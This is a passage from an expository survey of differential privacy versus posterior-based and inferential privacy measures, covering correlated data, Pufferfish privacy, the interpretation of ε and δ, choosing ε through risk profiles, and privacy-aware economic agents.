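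Stronger privacy can hurt buyers in other cases. Cummings shows this with values that follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values are rarer but have no upper limit. If the average value is 1 and the better offer is again worth 1 more than the worse one, the seller's best price is 1 however accurate the record is. Buyers then keep more of the benefit of being recognised. Their surplus is (1 − q) + e^−(2 − 2q), which falls from 1 at q = 1 to about 0.86 at q = 0.75.

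A change in ε can also move the market to a different kind of equilibrium. Suppose values are again evenly spread, but the advertiser shows the better offer only if its belief exceeds 0.55. At q = 0.65, the offer depends on the record, and buyers' surplus is 0.56. At q = 0.60, even a "bought" record does not raise the advertiser's belief above 0.55, so everybody gets the worse offer. The surplus falls to 0.125, although ε has only fallen from 0.62 to 0.41.

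With a threshold of 0.45, the same change has the opposite effect. At any q below 0.60, the advertiser shows everyone the better offer, and buyers' surplus is 1.125. At q = 0.65, the advertiser chooses each offer based on the record, and the surplus is again 0.56. A regulator who knew everything about this market except whether the threshold was 0.45 or 0.55 could not tell whether a stricter rule would help or hurt buyers.

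Cummings and colleagues conclude that anyone who sets privacy policy should consider how people will respond to it. They contrast their model with earlier work that assumed the cost of privacy loss always rises with ε. In their model, the cost comes from the game and can fall as ε rises. *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* reports a similar reversal, a negative cost of privacy, among agents that jointly control a system.

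### What the guarantee still covers

A defender of differential privacy can reply that the guarantee still holds. It protects the purchase, whatever the price and whoever else buys, but the advertiser is interested in the consumer's type.

The guarantee also limits what the advertiser can learn about the type, because the type affects the record only through the purchase. At q = 0.75, no record can change the odds on the type by more than a factor of 3, and a "bought" record changes them by a factor of 1.35. At q = 0.90, the limit is 9 and a "bought" record changes the odds by a factor of 1.19. Stronger privacy always lowers the limit, but the advertiser can learn more even as the limit falls.

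The reply is correct, but it doesn't address the choice a regulator faces. Differential privacy compares two actions by one consumer in a market where ε and everyone else's behaviour are fixed, whereas a regulator choosing between two values of ε compares two markets with different prices and different buyers. Cummings and colleagues accept that the usual reasoning holds for data already collected, but their results concern rules that people know about before they act.

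### When nobody knows the later game

The model is highly simplified, with one purchase, two types and two offers, and everybody knows the distribution of values, the accuracy of the record and the advertiser's threshold. It also requires consumers to work out how a purchase will affect an offer from a different company. Consumers who never make that connection would buy as if the record did not exist, and the advertiser would then always learn more from a more accurate record.

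Even within the model, a prediction is not always possible. With a threshold of 0.55, none of the three kinds of equilibrium exists when q is between 0.60 and about 0.61, or above about 0.88. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky point out the underlying difficulty, which is that an observer with only a few possible actions switches abruptly between them at certain beliefs. The agent's payoff jumps at those beliefs, so their proof that an equilibrium exists no longer applies.

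Without knowledge of the later game, the approach loses most of its predictive power. In joint work included in Cummings's thesis, Cummings, Federico Echenique and Adam Wierman prove that when consumers care about what their choices reveal, any pattern of choices is consistent with any preferences over the goods themselves, since a concern for privacy can always explain the difference. This remains true if people care about privacy only because of later consequences, unless one assumes something about what the observer might do. One way to restore some predictive power, suggested in the thesis, is to assume that the harm from privacy loss is subtracted from the value of the good.

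The view itself is also open to objection. If somebody secretly reads a neighbour's diary and never acts on it, the neighbour is no worse off in any later dealing and so, on this view, has lost no privacy. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky list embarrassment at being watched as a separate concern, which can arise even when the observer learns nothing new, as in a public toilet. A defender of the view could count such feelings as harms too, but would then have to assume their size, as in models with a built-in taste for privacy.

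## Whether inferences drawn from other people's data count as privacy loss

Other people's records can expose a person. If a disease runs in families, for example, a son's test result is evidence about his mother. When people's data are correlated like this, an output can reveal a great deal about someone whose own record hardly affected it. A posterior-based measure counts everything an observer learns about that person as privacy loss, whereas differential privacy limits only what the person's own record contributes.

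Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, describe an attack of this kind on location data from the social network Gowalla. They used friendships between users to infer the users' locations from differentially private answers. They conclude that differential privacy "implicitly assumes" independent records, and propose a variant that accounts for the dependence between records when adding noise. The data holder must then know how strong the dependence is. Overestimating it is safe, but underestimating it can leave people with less protection than the variant promises.

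### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised the problem in their 2011 paper *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Machanavajjhala's 2012 lecture *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* summarises the result that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the observer knows.

Suppose an observer is certain that a hospital's database is one of two possibilities, one with no cancer patients and one with 10,000, and that Bob's record differs between them. If the observer learns which database is real, they also learn Bob's record. A rule that protects Bob from every conceivable observer must therefore make each output almost equally likely under both databases. The same applies to any other pair, because any two databases differ in somebody's record. At ε = 0.1, no output could be more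 than about 11% more likely with 10,000 cancer patients than with none, so the hospital could publish nothing useful about cancer.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, respond with a framework that makes the assumptions explicit. An expert in the field first lists the potential secrets, such as "Bob has cancer". The expert then chooses pairs of secrets that observers should be unable to tell apart. Pairing "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" hides which disease Bob has but still lets observers learn that he is ill. Finally, the expert chooses a set of probability distributions over databases, each representing one possible observer's beliefs. A mechanism M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every chosen pair of secrets s and s′, every distribution θ under which both are possible, and every output o,

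Pr[M = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M = o | s′, θ]

and the same holds with s and s′ exchanged. By Bayes' rule, no output can then change any of these observers' odds between the two secrets by more than a factor of e^ε. Inferential privacy is the special case with a single prior, in which the secrets are the possible values of one person's data.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that differential privacy is equivalent to Pufferfish privacy against all observers who treat people's records as independent. The equivalence fails if we also include an observer who believes some records are correlated, and some ε-differentially private mechanisms can change that observer's odds by a factor of more than e^ε. The abstract of their 2012 conference paper, *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy*, describes this result as a proof that differential privacy "assumes independence between records".

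Pufferfish guarantees depend on the chosen set of beliefs, and they do not always add up over several releases. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a secret bit, and the only belief in the set is that all four combinations are equally likely. One release gives whether the two bits match, and another gives Bob's bit. Neither release alone reveals anything about Alice's bit, but together they reveal it. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) recommends designing a differentially private mechanism and translating its ε into a Pufferfish guarantee, so that losses add up as they do under differential privacy.

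### Facts that nobody can withhold

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied to Liu and colleagues in the comments on their post. He argued that differential privacy protects the data people hand over, however the data are correlated, but does not guarantee protection for facts they could not keep secret by withholding their data. Mittal answered that such facts are common in social and genetic data, since removing one's own genome from a database may not help if a close relative's genome is still there. McSherry agreed, but replied that "your genomic information is not *your* secret", and that it is an ethical question whether people may suppress a relative's contribution to protect themselves.

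The two sides do not disagree about the mathematics, but one of Liu's answers in the same exchange measures the loss from the wrong starting point. Liu reports that an observer who knows about the dependence between records gains information even at ε = 0. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so nobody can learn anything about the data from it. Anything the observer can infer comes from knowledge of people's friendships, which belongs in the prior.

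A similar argument arose over the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues used surnames and addresses to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Predictions based on differentially private census data were about as accurate as those based on the 2010 data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system may not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, reply that the method uses a general relationship between name, place and ethnicity, so the prediction for a voter can change if they move to another part of the country. In their view, calling such a prediction a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to any measure that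 compares beliefs before and after a release.

This reply is convincing for the voters, because the relationship would be the same without the records of any one voter or that voter's family. It is less convincing for a woman whose identical twin has joined a genetic database, because what observers learn about her comes from one person's record rather than from a pattern among thousands of strangers. Differential privacy also limits the influence of the twin's record, though, so she keeps some protection, and analysts can calculate how much.

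### From twins to clones

Ghosh and Kleinberg take the position of a regulator who can require ε-differential privacy but cannot choose the mechanism. They ask how large the inferential loss ν can be for a given prior.

They begin with identical twins, Athena and Adina, whose data always match. An observer who knows this compares only the database where both have a 0 with the one where both have a 1. These differ in two records, so ν can reach 2ε, the bound that differential privacy gives for a group of two. With n clones it can reach nε. At ε = 0.1, the odds on Athena's bit can change by a factor of up to 1.22 if she has one twin in the database, and by a factor of up to about 22,000 if the database consists of 100 clones.

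Most relatives are not clones. Ghosh and Kleinberg give an exact formula for the worst case when the data are positively affiliated. This means, roughly, that a 1 in one person's record never makes a 1 less likely in another's, whatever the remaining records contain. Let K be the total number of ones, including Athena's own bit xₐ. Then

ν = ln( E[e^−εK | xₐ = 0] / E[e^−εK | xₐ = 1] )

or the corresponding expression for the number of zeros, if that is larger. Suppose that a mother and son are each equally likely to carry a gene and that their results match with probability 0.75. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives ν = 0.15, halfway between the values for strangers and for twins.

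An ordinary mechanism, which just adds Laplace noise to the sum, produces this worst case. At ε = 0.1, the probability that the published count is zero or less is 0.50 if nobody has the gene, 0.45 if one person has it, and 0.18 if ten people do. Each additional carrier multiplies this probability by e^−0.1, the largest reduction that differential privacy allows at this ε. If Athena's having the gene makes other carriers more likely, these reductions accumulate, and a very low count becomes strong evidence that she does not have it. Because the noisy count is the worst case, a regulator who finds its privacy loss acceptable can also accept the loss from any other ε-differentially private mechanism applied to the same data.

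This does not hold if the analyst has checked only that no two people's data are negatively correlated. Ghosh and Kleinberg construct a counterexample that works with 31 people, Athena and ten groups of three. The number of ones in each group is odd if Athena has a 1 and even if she has a 0. Any two people's data are independent, so the data pass the analyst's check. But at ε = 0.1, a noisy count of the groups with an odd number of ones, treating Athena as a group of one, gives a loss of at least 1.1, while a noisy count of all the ones gives only about 0.1.

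### When weak influences add up

For data that need not be positively affiliated, Ghosh and Kleinberg prove a bound based on how strongly people's data depend on one another. To find Byron's influence on Ada, one holds everybody else's data fixed, changes only Byron's, and finds the largest factor by which this can alter the probability of anything about Ada. The influence is half the logarithm of that factor. An influence matrix has a row for each person, listing everyone else's influence on them. If no row adds up to more than 1 − δ, then

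ν ≤ 2ε/δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, ν is at most 0.4. An observer who starts out 50% sure of something about Ada can then become at most 60% sure, compared with 52.5% if the records were independent. A total influence of 0.5 could come from one relative whose data can change a probability about Ada by a factor of 2.7, or from ten acquaintances whose data can each change it by a factor of 1.1.

The bound has δ in the denominator because influence can also be indirect. An observer can learn about Ada from her friends, and about those friends from their own friends. If each person's total influence from others is 0.5, the contributions are at most 1 for Ada's own record, 0.5 for direct influences, 0.25 for influences through one other person, and so on. These add up to 2, which is 1/δ. At δ = 0.01 the sum is 100. The sum grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee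 when total influence reaches 1.

The bound can also be much higher than the true loss. The mother and son have an influence of 0.55 on each other, which gives a bound of 0.44, but the true loss is 0.15. Identical twins have infinite influence on each other, so the theorem does not apply to them, yet their loss is at most 2ε.

In large networks, however, the loss can grow in this way. Ghosh and Kleinberg imagine a database of Zeus and all his descendants, in which each child's bit matches the parent's with probability p. Suppose everyone has two children. Changing Zeus's bit from 0 to 1 raises the probability that a given child has a 1 by 2p − 1, and that a given grandchild has a 1 by (2p − 1)². Each generation is twice as large as the last, so its contribution to the loss is 2(2p − 1) times the previous generation's. At p = 0.7 this factor is 0.8 and the contributions shrink, but at p =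 0.8 it is 1.2 and they grow. For very small ε, the ratios of ν to ε for Zeus are as follows.

| Generations after Zeus | People | ν/ε if p = 0.7 | ν/ε if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | 5.0 | 225 |

At p = 0.7, Zeus's exposure comes mainly from close relatives, while at p = 0.8 it comes mainly from a huge number of distant ones. The threshold for families of this shape is p = 0.75. Below it, a regulator can achieve any desired ν by making ε small enough, but above it, there is a level of ν that no positive ε can guarantee for families of every size.

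Ghosh and Kleinberg use the mathematics that physicists use to describe such thresholds in magnets, where small changes in temperature can have large effects. They show that, for some distributions of data, raising ε from 0.19 to 0.20 can raise ν from 0.2 to 20. Such a jump needs at least 100 people, because ν can never exceed nε, where n is the number of people. They prove only that such distributions exist, and real datasets may not resemble them.

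### Both rules on one graph

Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier*, represent differential privacy and inferential privacy with graphs. Each point is a possible database, and a line between two points means that no output may change the odds between them by more than a factor of e^ε. For differential privacy, lines connect only neighbouring databases, while for inferential privacy, as Xu and Zhao define it, they connect every pair.

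If Ada and Byron each have one bit, there are four possible databases. For differential privacy, lines join the databases that differ in one person's bit, forming a square with (0,0) and (1,1) at opposite corners. The odds may change by a factor of up to e^ε along each line. Getting from (0,0) to (1,1) takes two lines, through (0,1) for example, so the odds between them may change by up to e^(2ε). Inferential privacy adds the two diagonals, which reduces this limit to e^ε.

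Suppose Ada and Byron each use randomized response and tell the truth with probability 2/3, so ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Both answer "yes". The table compares an observer who considers all four possible databases equally likely with one who is sure that Ada's and Byron's bits match.

| Database (Ada, Byron) | Probability of two "yes" answers | Posterior if independent | Posterior if they always match |
|---|---|---|---|
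| (0,0) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| (0,1) | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/5 |

For both observers, the odds between (1,1) and (0,0) go from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of e^(2ε). But the first observer's odds that Ada has a 1 rise only to 2:1, because (0,1) and (1,0) are still possible for that observer, while the second observer's odds rise to 4:1. Both cases have the same mechanism and the same limits on the graph. The prior affects only how the odds between databases translate into odds about Ada.

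Drawing every line would protect Ada whatever the observer believed about her and Byron. But this is the condition Kifer and Machanavajjhala derived for observers with arbitrary beliefs, so it rules out useful results for a large database. Xu and Zhao attribute the condition to Ghosh and Kleinberg, but Ghosh and Kleinberg's own definition is less strict when each point is a whole database. It limits only how much the odds between two values of one person's data can change, under a given prior. The first observer's odds about Ada satisfy that limit at ν = ln 2, even though the odds between two of the databases have quadrupled.

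An organisation's own earlier publications can also create correlation. If a clinic has announced that exactly one of Ada and Byron has a 1, only (0,1) and (1,0) remain possible, and these too are opposite corners of the square. In a larger example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, the publisher of a table of counts has already released the exact sum of every two adjacent counts, so anybody who knows one count can work out all the others. If the publisher now adds Laplace noise to each of 100 counts at ε = 0.1, each noisy count provides a separate estimate of the first one. Averaging these estimates removes most of the noise, just as asking the same question 100 times would. McSherry's point about facts that nobody can withhold does not apply here, because the publisher created the correlation by releasing exact sums.

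### Protection from the inference or from taking part

The right standard for a given use depends on whether a person is owed protection from the inference itself or only from the consequences of taking part. Kifer and Machanavajjhala compare the usual argument for differential privacy to a non-cooperative game, in which each person decides alone whether to have their record deleted. A patient deciding whether to join a survey is in this position and needs to know how much difference their own record would make, which ε limits. What observers can infer matters more when people could refuse as a group or avoid generating the data.

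Inferences can also affect people who were never asked to take part. If Athena's twin joins a genetic database and Athena does not, Athena's personal ε is 0 because her own record has no effect on the output, but her inferential loss can be as large as her twin's ε. A company that promises only to limit the effects of taking part gives Athena no new protection for her own record, although its limit on her twin's record also protects her. If a regulator decides that people like Athena are owed protection from the inference, the calculation has to include their relatives.

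One way to do this is to treat a group of relatives as a single record, so that a family of five needs five times as much noise. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) notes that this works but that the noise becomes unmanageable as groups grow. Ghosh and Kleinberg's bound is an alternative when correlations are weak. To keep ν below 0.1 when δ = 0.5, the regulator would set ε at 0.025, which requires four times as much noise as ε = 0.1.

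Neither method can extend the same protection to everyone who smokes. An observer who doesn't yet know how dangerous smoking is will treat all smokers' records as correlated, because each case of cancer among them raises the observer's estimate of the other smokers' risk. The study is meant to detect those correlations.

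## What a differential privacy guarantee implies about beliefs, and what it does not

When people's records are independent, a limit on ε limits how far an output can move an observer's beliefs about any one person. The reverse does not hold, because a rule can have an infinite ε even when a posterior-based measure shows only small changes in belief.

### From ε to the largest posterior

Suppose a person's secret has two possible values, and the observer starts by giving one of them probability π. An output has probability a if the person has that value and probability b if not. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

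πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

This rises with the ratio a/b, which ε-differential privacy keeps at or below e^ε. The largest possible posterior is therefore

πe^ε / (1 − π + πe^ε)

The observer may also be unsure about everyone else's records. If those records are independent of this person's, a and b are averages over the same distribution of those records, so their ratio has the same limit. Randomized response reaches this limit. The formula also works for a secret with many values, if π is the probability of one value and the other values are treated as a single alternative.

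| ε | Largest posterior from 0.01 | Largest posterior from 0.50 | Relative entropy from 0.01 | Relative entropy from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.525 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.731 | 0.010 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.993 | 2.09 | 0.653 |

At ε = 0.1, an observer learns almost nothing about a person's diagnosis, whether they started out undecided or thought it very unlikely. At ε = 5, the undecided observer can become almost certain, and the one who thought the diagnosis very unlikely can end up thinking it more likely than not. Triastcyn and Faltings (2020), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning*, give the example of a small town where one resident earns far more than anybody else. An observer who starts out undecided about whether this person lives there, and then sees a noisy average income, could be right up to 88% of the time at ε = 2 and 99.33%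 at ε = 5. Triastcyn and Faltings call such a guarantee "hardly better than no guarantee at all".

These figures are upper limits, and many outputs stay well below them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, by Daniel Kifer and colleagues, mostly at the US Census Bureau, considers a person whose secret goes through randomized response twice. If each answer is true with probability 0.75, the total ε is 2 ln 3, or about 2.20, so the odds can change by a factor of 9. For an evader, there is a 56% chance that both answers are true and the odds of evasion rise by that factor. There is a 38% chance that the answers contradict each other, which leaves the odds unchanged, and a 6% chance that both are false, which lowers the odds by a factor of 9.

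The last two columns of the table give the relative entropy between the prior and the largest posterior. This relative entropy is at most ε because de Fondeville's bound limits the ratio of posterior to prior to at most e^ε for every type. The logarithm of each ratio is therefore at most ε, and relative entropy is a weighted average of these logarithms. Mutual information averages relative entropy over outputs, so it is also at most ε. A seller whose observations of buyers' types are ε-differentially private therefore satisfies Eilat and colleagues' Bayesian privacy with a limit of κ = ε, for any prior over types.

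A standard inequality for bounded quantities shows that relative entropy also cannot exceed ε²/8, which is much lower than the simple bound of ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, for example, ε²/8 is 0.00125. A regulator who wanted relative entropy below 0.1 and relied on the simple bound would require ε = 0.1, when about 0.89 would be enough.

### Why a limit on beliefs does not give differential privacy

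If a menu has two items and each attracts half the buyers, the relative entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, so a Bayesian privacy limit of κ = 1 permits the menu. But a buyer in the lower half of types never chooses the better item, so the likelihood ratio between a high type and a low type is infinite, as is ε. Differential privacy with any finite ε would forbid this menu and every other menu from which different types reliably choose different items.

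How much this matters depends on which fact is sensitive. The menu still hides a good deal about a buyer's exact type, but it gives no protection to buyers who mind the seller knowing which half they are in. Revealing a secret with two equally likely values produces a relative entropy of exactly ln 2, so a limit of ln 2 or more allows such a secret to be fully revealed.

Averaging over outputs creates another gap between mutual information and ε, because a rare output that reveals everything adds little to the average. Suppose a system holds the result of a fair coin toss. With probability 0.001 it publishes the result, and otherwise it publishes nothing. The mutual information is 0.001 · ln 2, or about 0.0007 nats, which is less than randomized response with ε = 0.1 would give. Yet the output "heads" is impossible if the coin landed tails, so ε is infinite. Limiting the relative entropy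 between posterior and prior to 0.5 nats for every output, instead of on average, would exclude this system, since publishing the result gives a relative entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Limits on mutual information can come closer to differential privacy if they apply to more than one prior. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) builds on Paul Cuff and Lanqing Yu's formulation of differential privacy in terms of mutual information. It shows that Pufferfish privacy implies its mutual-information counterpart, and that the reverse holds only under certain conditions.

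### What δ allows

The coin-publishing rule satisfies the weaker (ε, δ) condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Raising ε cannot reduce δ, because "heads" has probability 0.001 under one result and zero under the other, and zero times e^ε is still zero. Requiring a δ of one in a million would therefore exclude the rule. If an agency accepted 0.001 and applied the rule separately to a million people's secrets, it would expose about a thousand of them.

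With Gaussian noise, by contrast, δ keeps falling towards zero as ε rises. If an agency adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to a count, δ is about 0.007 at ε = 1 and about 0.00001 at ε = 2. Kifer and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs for a mechanism. If the curve levels off above zero, the mechanism may sometimes expose somebody completely, while a curve that falls to zero rules this out.

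They also warn against reading δ as the probability that the odds change by more than a factor of e^ε. For the noisy count at ε = 1, the chance that the output favours the truth by more than a factor of e is about 4%, roughly six times δ, because δ counts only the probability in excess of what the e^ε factor allows. If an output has probability 0.030 under the true database and 0.010 under its neighbour, the factor allows 0.027 at ε = 1, so only 0.003 counts towards δ. They propose a variant, probabilistically bounded differential privacy, whose δ does limit the chance of too large a change, even after an observer processes the output further.

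### Testing how often the limit fails

With δ above zero, the largest-posterior formula can fail for some outputs. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, study how often this happens when an observer wants to know whether a particular person is in a dataset. Their observer knows the whole population and every member of the dataset except one. They prove that, outside certain "bad regions" of outputs, the ratio of posterior to prior lies between

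1 / (π + (1 − π)e^ε) and 1 / (π + (1 − π)e^−ε)

The upper limit is the largest-posterior formula divided by π. The ε here must be somewhat larger than the ε in the (ε, δ) guarantee. For example, a mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6 keeps the likelihood ratio for any two neighbouring datasets within e^1.14, except for outputs whose total probability is at most 10^−5.

However, each alternative dataset has its own bad region, and there may be thousands of possible missing members. Adding up the probabilities can give a useless total above 1. Sørensen and colleagues derive an exact formula for the combined region under Gaussian noise, then use simulation to check how often the limits fail.

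Each simulated case has a population of 100 people, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The program draws a dataset, usually of 90 people, and publishes their numbers with Gaussian noise. The observer knows 89 of the members and considers the remaining 11 people equally likely to be the last one. For every setting of the parameters, the program draws 1,000 datasets, makes a million noisy releases from each, and computes the observer's posterior for every release.

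With δ at about 0.08 and ε between 0.2 and 2, the theoretical limit on the failure rate was about 1.5%. The observed rate was about 100 times lower. Sørensen and colleagues explain that the observer's posterior depends on the average over all candidates, so an output may fall in the bad region for one candidate but be offset by the others. The gap disappeared when the dataset had 99 members, because only one alternative candidate remained and no averaging took place.

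The result suggests that a designer who relies on the theoretical limit will usually add more noise than necessary. But the experiment used a δ of 0.08, which is far larger than anyone should use in practice, and smaller values would have required too much computing to test. It also tested only one kind of noise and one question, whether somebody is in the data. Sørensen and colleagues credit James Bailie and Ruobin Gong (2024) with a bound that, under the stronger condition that δ = 0, limits the posterior-to-prior ratio for any inference an observer might draw, including attempts to reconstruct records.

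### The same ε, with more useful results

For each prior, ε limits the posteriors that a publication may produce. Schmutte and Yoder use this limit to find the most useful publication for a given ε. They start with the data users' prior and identify every posterior over whole databases that differential privacy permits. These posteriors form a region with flat sides and corners, with the prior inside it. A designer then chooses posteriors in this region, and how often each occurs, so that they average to the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. The designer needs only the corners, since users can always ignore extra information.

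Their example is a school district that must decide how many places to create for young children. An agency knows how many children under four live in each of 100 households. Each household has none with probability 0.89, one with probability 0.09 and two with probability 0.02. The district wants to minimize the squared error of its estimate of the total, and the agency must keep ε at 1.

| What the agency publishes | Expected squared error |
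|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.31 |
| The total with geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise | 5.09 |
| The total with the best noise that depends only on the total | 4.95 |
| The best output that may depend on every household's record | 3.78 |

The best output reduces the error by 26% compared with geometric noise at the same ε. One household can change the total by 2. If the output depends only on the total, any two databases whose totals differ by 2 or less must produce similar outputs, even if they differ in dozens of households. A mechanism that uses the full database has to meet the limit only for neighbouring databases.

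This advantage disappears if the district needs only the number of households with young children and has no prior reason to distinguish one household from another. Noise that depends on the count alone is then always optimal. Schmutte and Yoder prove that geometric noise is optimal whenever a user who expects a higher count prefers a higher action, such as buying more school buses.

The improvement depends on the agency's prior about how many children households tend to have. If that prior is wrong, the school district may get a less useful statistic, but ε is still 1.

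### Choosing ε from acceptable posteriors

An agency that finds ε hard to interpret can first decide which posteriors it would accept and then derive ε from them. In *Prior-itizing Privacy*, Kazan and Reiter (2023) ask the agency for a risk profile, which sets the highest tolerable posterior for each prior. For each prior, they compute the largest ε that keeps the posterior within this limit, and then they take the smallest of these values.

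In their worked example, a county in North Carolina wants to publish its number of infant deaths in 2020. It had 4,012 births, and a federal target allowed at most 6.0 deaths per 1,000 births. If the true rate were 0.25 per 1,000 above or below the target, the county would want less than a 10% chance that noise put the published rate on the wrong side. This is demanding because 0.25 per 1,000 is only about one death in this county.

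The most permissive profile that Kazan and Reiter test lets an observer's probability that a given child is in the data rise to 0.5 or to five times the prior, whichever is higher. The limit on ε is tightest at a prior of 0.10, which may rise to 0.50. This changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9, so ε may be at most ln 9, or about 2.20. A prior of 0.01 may also rise to 0.50, which would allow ε = 4.60. Above a prior of 0.20, five times the prior is more than 1, so the profile sets no limit. A flat rule that no probability may rise more than fivefold would require ε to be at most 1.61. At ε = 2.20, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.53 deaths, and Kazan and Reiter find that none of the stricter profiles they tested meets the county's accuracy goal.

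The right ε can depend as much on what an agency assumes observers know as on the risk it accepts. Suppose an agency surveys 5% of a region's residents about cancer. It wants to keep an observer's posterior probability that a given resident took part and has cancer at or below 0.10 or three times the prior, whichever is higher. Kazan and Reiter's formula gives ε = 1.16 if observers do not know who took part, and 0.59 if an observer knows that the resident did. The second value is lower because their ε applies to adding or removing a record, so changing a known participant's answer can change the odds by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

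The method requires an observer whose beliefs about other people's records do not depend on the target's record, so it does not limit inferences from general findings such as the link between smoking and cancer.

### Worst cases, averages and mistaken priors

A promise about posteriors can fail if it assumes a single prior. Suppose an agency assumes that observers start at 0.01 and promises that nobody's posterior will exceed 0.10. The odds can then rise by at most a factor of 11, from 1:99 to 1:9, so the agency sets ε = ln 11, or about 2.40. An observer who starts at 0.05 can reach a posterior of about 0.37, which breaks the promise even though the limit on the odds still holds. Kazan and Reiter reduce this risk by taking the smallest ε over a range of priors, which makes their method closer to a worst-case measure than to an average one.

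The drawback of a worst-case limit is that the most exposed person determines the noise for everybody. In the town with one very rich resident, most people's incomes barely affect the average, so the noise hides them far better than ε implies. Triastcyn and Faltings therefore propose a guarantee that treats the person whose record changes as a random draw from the population. For some image datasets, this reduces the reported ε from 8 to 0.5. However, much of that reduction occurs because the new ε measures the protection of a typical person instead of the most exposed one. The guarantee allows rare exceptions, and the rich resident, who has the most reason to worry, may be one of them.

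Average-case measures are more useful than worst-case guarantees for comparing mechanisms. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* points out that ε-differential privacy is a threshold that many mechanisms meet and was never meant to rank them. Given a prior and a measure of what the eavesdropper could gain, a designer can calculate each mechanism's average risk and weigh it against the usefulness of the results. A differential privacy guarantee also limits how well the eavesdropper can do on average, whatever the prior, so a designer could use a worst-case ε to exclude dangerous mechanisms and an average measure to choose among the rest.

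### The values that organisations use

*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that ε is hard to choose because its consequences for privacy are hard to interpret. Kazan and Reiter quote Dwork's 2011 suggestion of 0.01, 0.1, or sometimes ln 2 or ln 3. They contrast this with 8.6 for OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau tool that shows where people live and work, 14 for Apple's iOS 10.1.1, and the equivalent of 17.14 for the 2020 census redistricting data. If each ε limited what an observer could learn about a single secret with a prior of 0.01, the posterior could reach 0.03 at ln 3, 0.98 at 8.6, and more than 0.9999 at 14.

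A large ε does not always make such posteriors likely. The census figure of 17.14 comes from a weaker condition and summarises many noisy counts. Kifer and colleagues give formulas for a simplified version with continuous Gaussian noise. By these formulas, for the pair of neighbouring databases that is easiest to tell apart, the logarithm of the change in odds would average about 2.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, and would exceed 17.14 less than once in a billion releases. A logarithm of 2.6 still multiplies the odds by about 14, which would move a prior of 0.01 to about 0.12. The Bureau's privacy team based its recommendations on what different settings would let an observer infer, rather than on ε alone.

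Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is meant to help organisations judge privacy claims. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. No finite ε above zero supports that guarantee by itself, because ε limits only how much the odds can change. In the final guidelines, published in March 2025, Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common mistakes in implementing the mathematics, which they call privacy hazards.

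One such mistake is to choose the mechanism after looking at the data. Schmutte and Yoder describe a designer who reads the database and then picks a rule that prints that database whatever the input. Because the output never changes, ε is 0, but anyone who sees the output learns every record. Kazan and Reiter avoid this problem by calculating ε without using the confidential data.

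## Whether differential privacy predicts how people who value privacy behave

An agency that has chosen ε still needs people to give it honest data, and people who value privacy may lie or refuse even when the protection is strong. To predict what they will do, researchers have modelled privacy-aware agents, whose payoff is the benefit they get from an outcome minus the harm from lost privacy. Differential privacy is better at limiting this harm than at measuring it, and models define this harm differently. *Take it or Leave it* (2012) lists three possibilities: the harm may depend on the mechanism's ε, on the mutual information between an agent's type and the output, or on the particular outcome.

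### Buying data at a price per unit of ε

Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, assume that a person bears a cost of v·ε when their data is used in an ε-differentially private way, where v varies from person to person. They derive this from the bound on future harm that applied to Mary and the medical study. If v is the value the person expects from later events, that bound is close to v·ε for small ε.

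In their model, an analyst wants to know how many of n people have an embarrassing medical condition. A hospital already holds the records, so nobody can lie about the condition, but people can exaggerate v to get a higher payment. The main theorem shows that to come within αn/4 of the true count with probability 2/3, the analyst has to buy an ε of at least 1/(αn) from at least (1 − α)n people. With 1,000 people and a permitted error of 50, the analyst needs an ε of at least 0.005 from at least 800 people. Sampling a small random group does not avoid this requirement, because everyone who might have been sampled loses some privacy.

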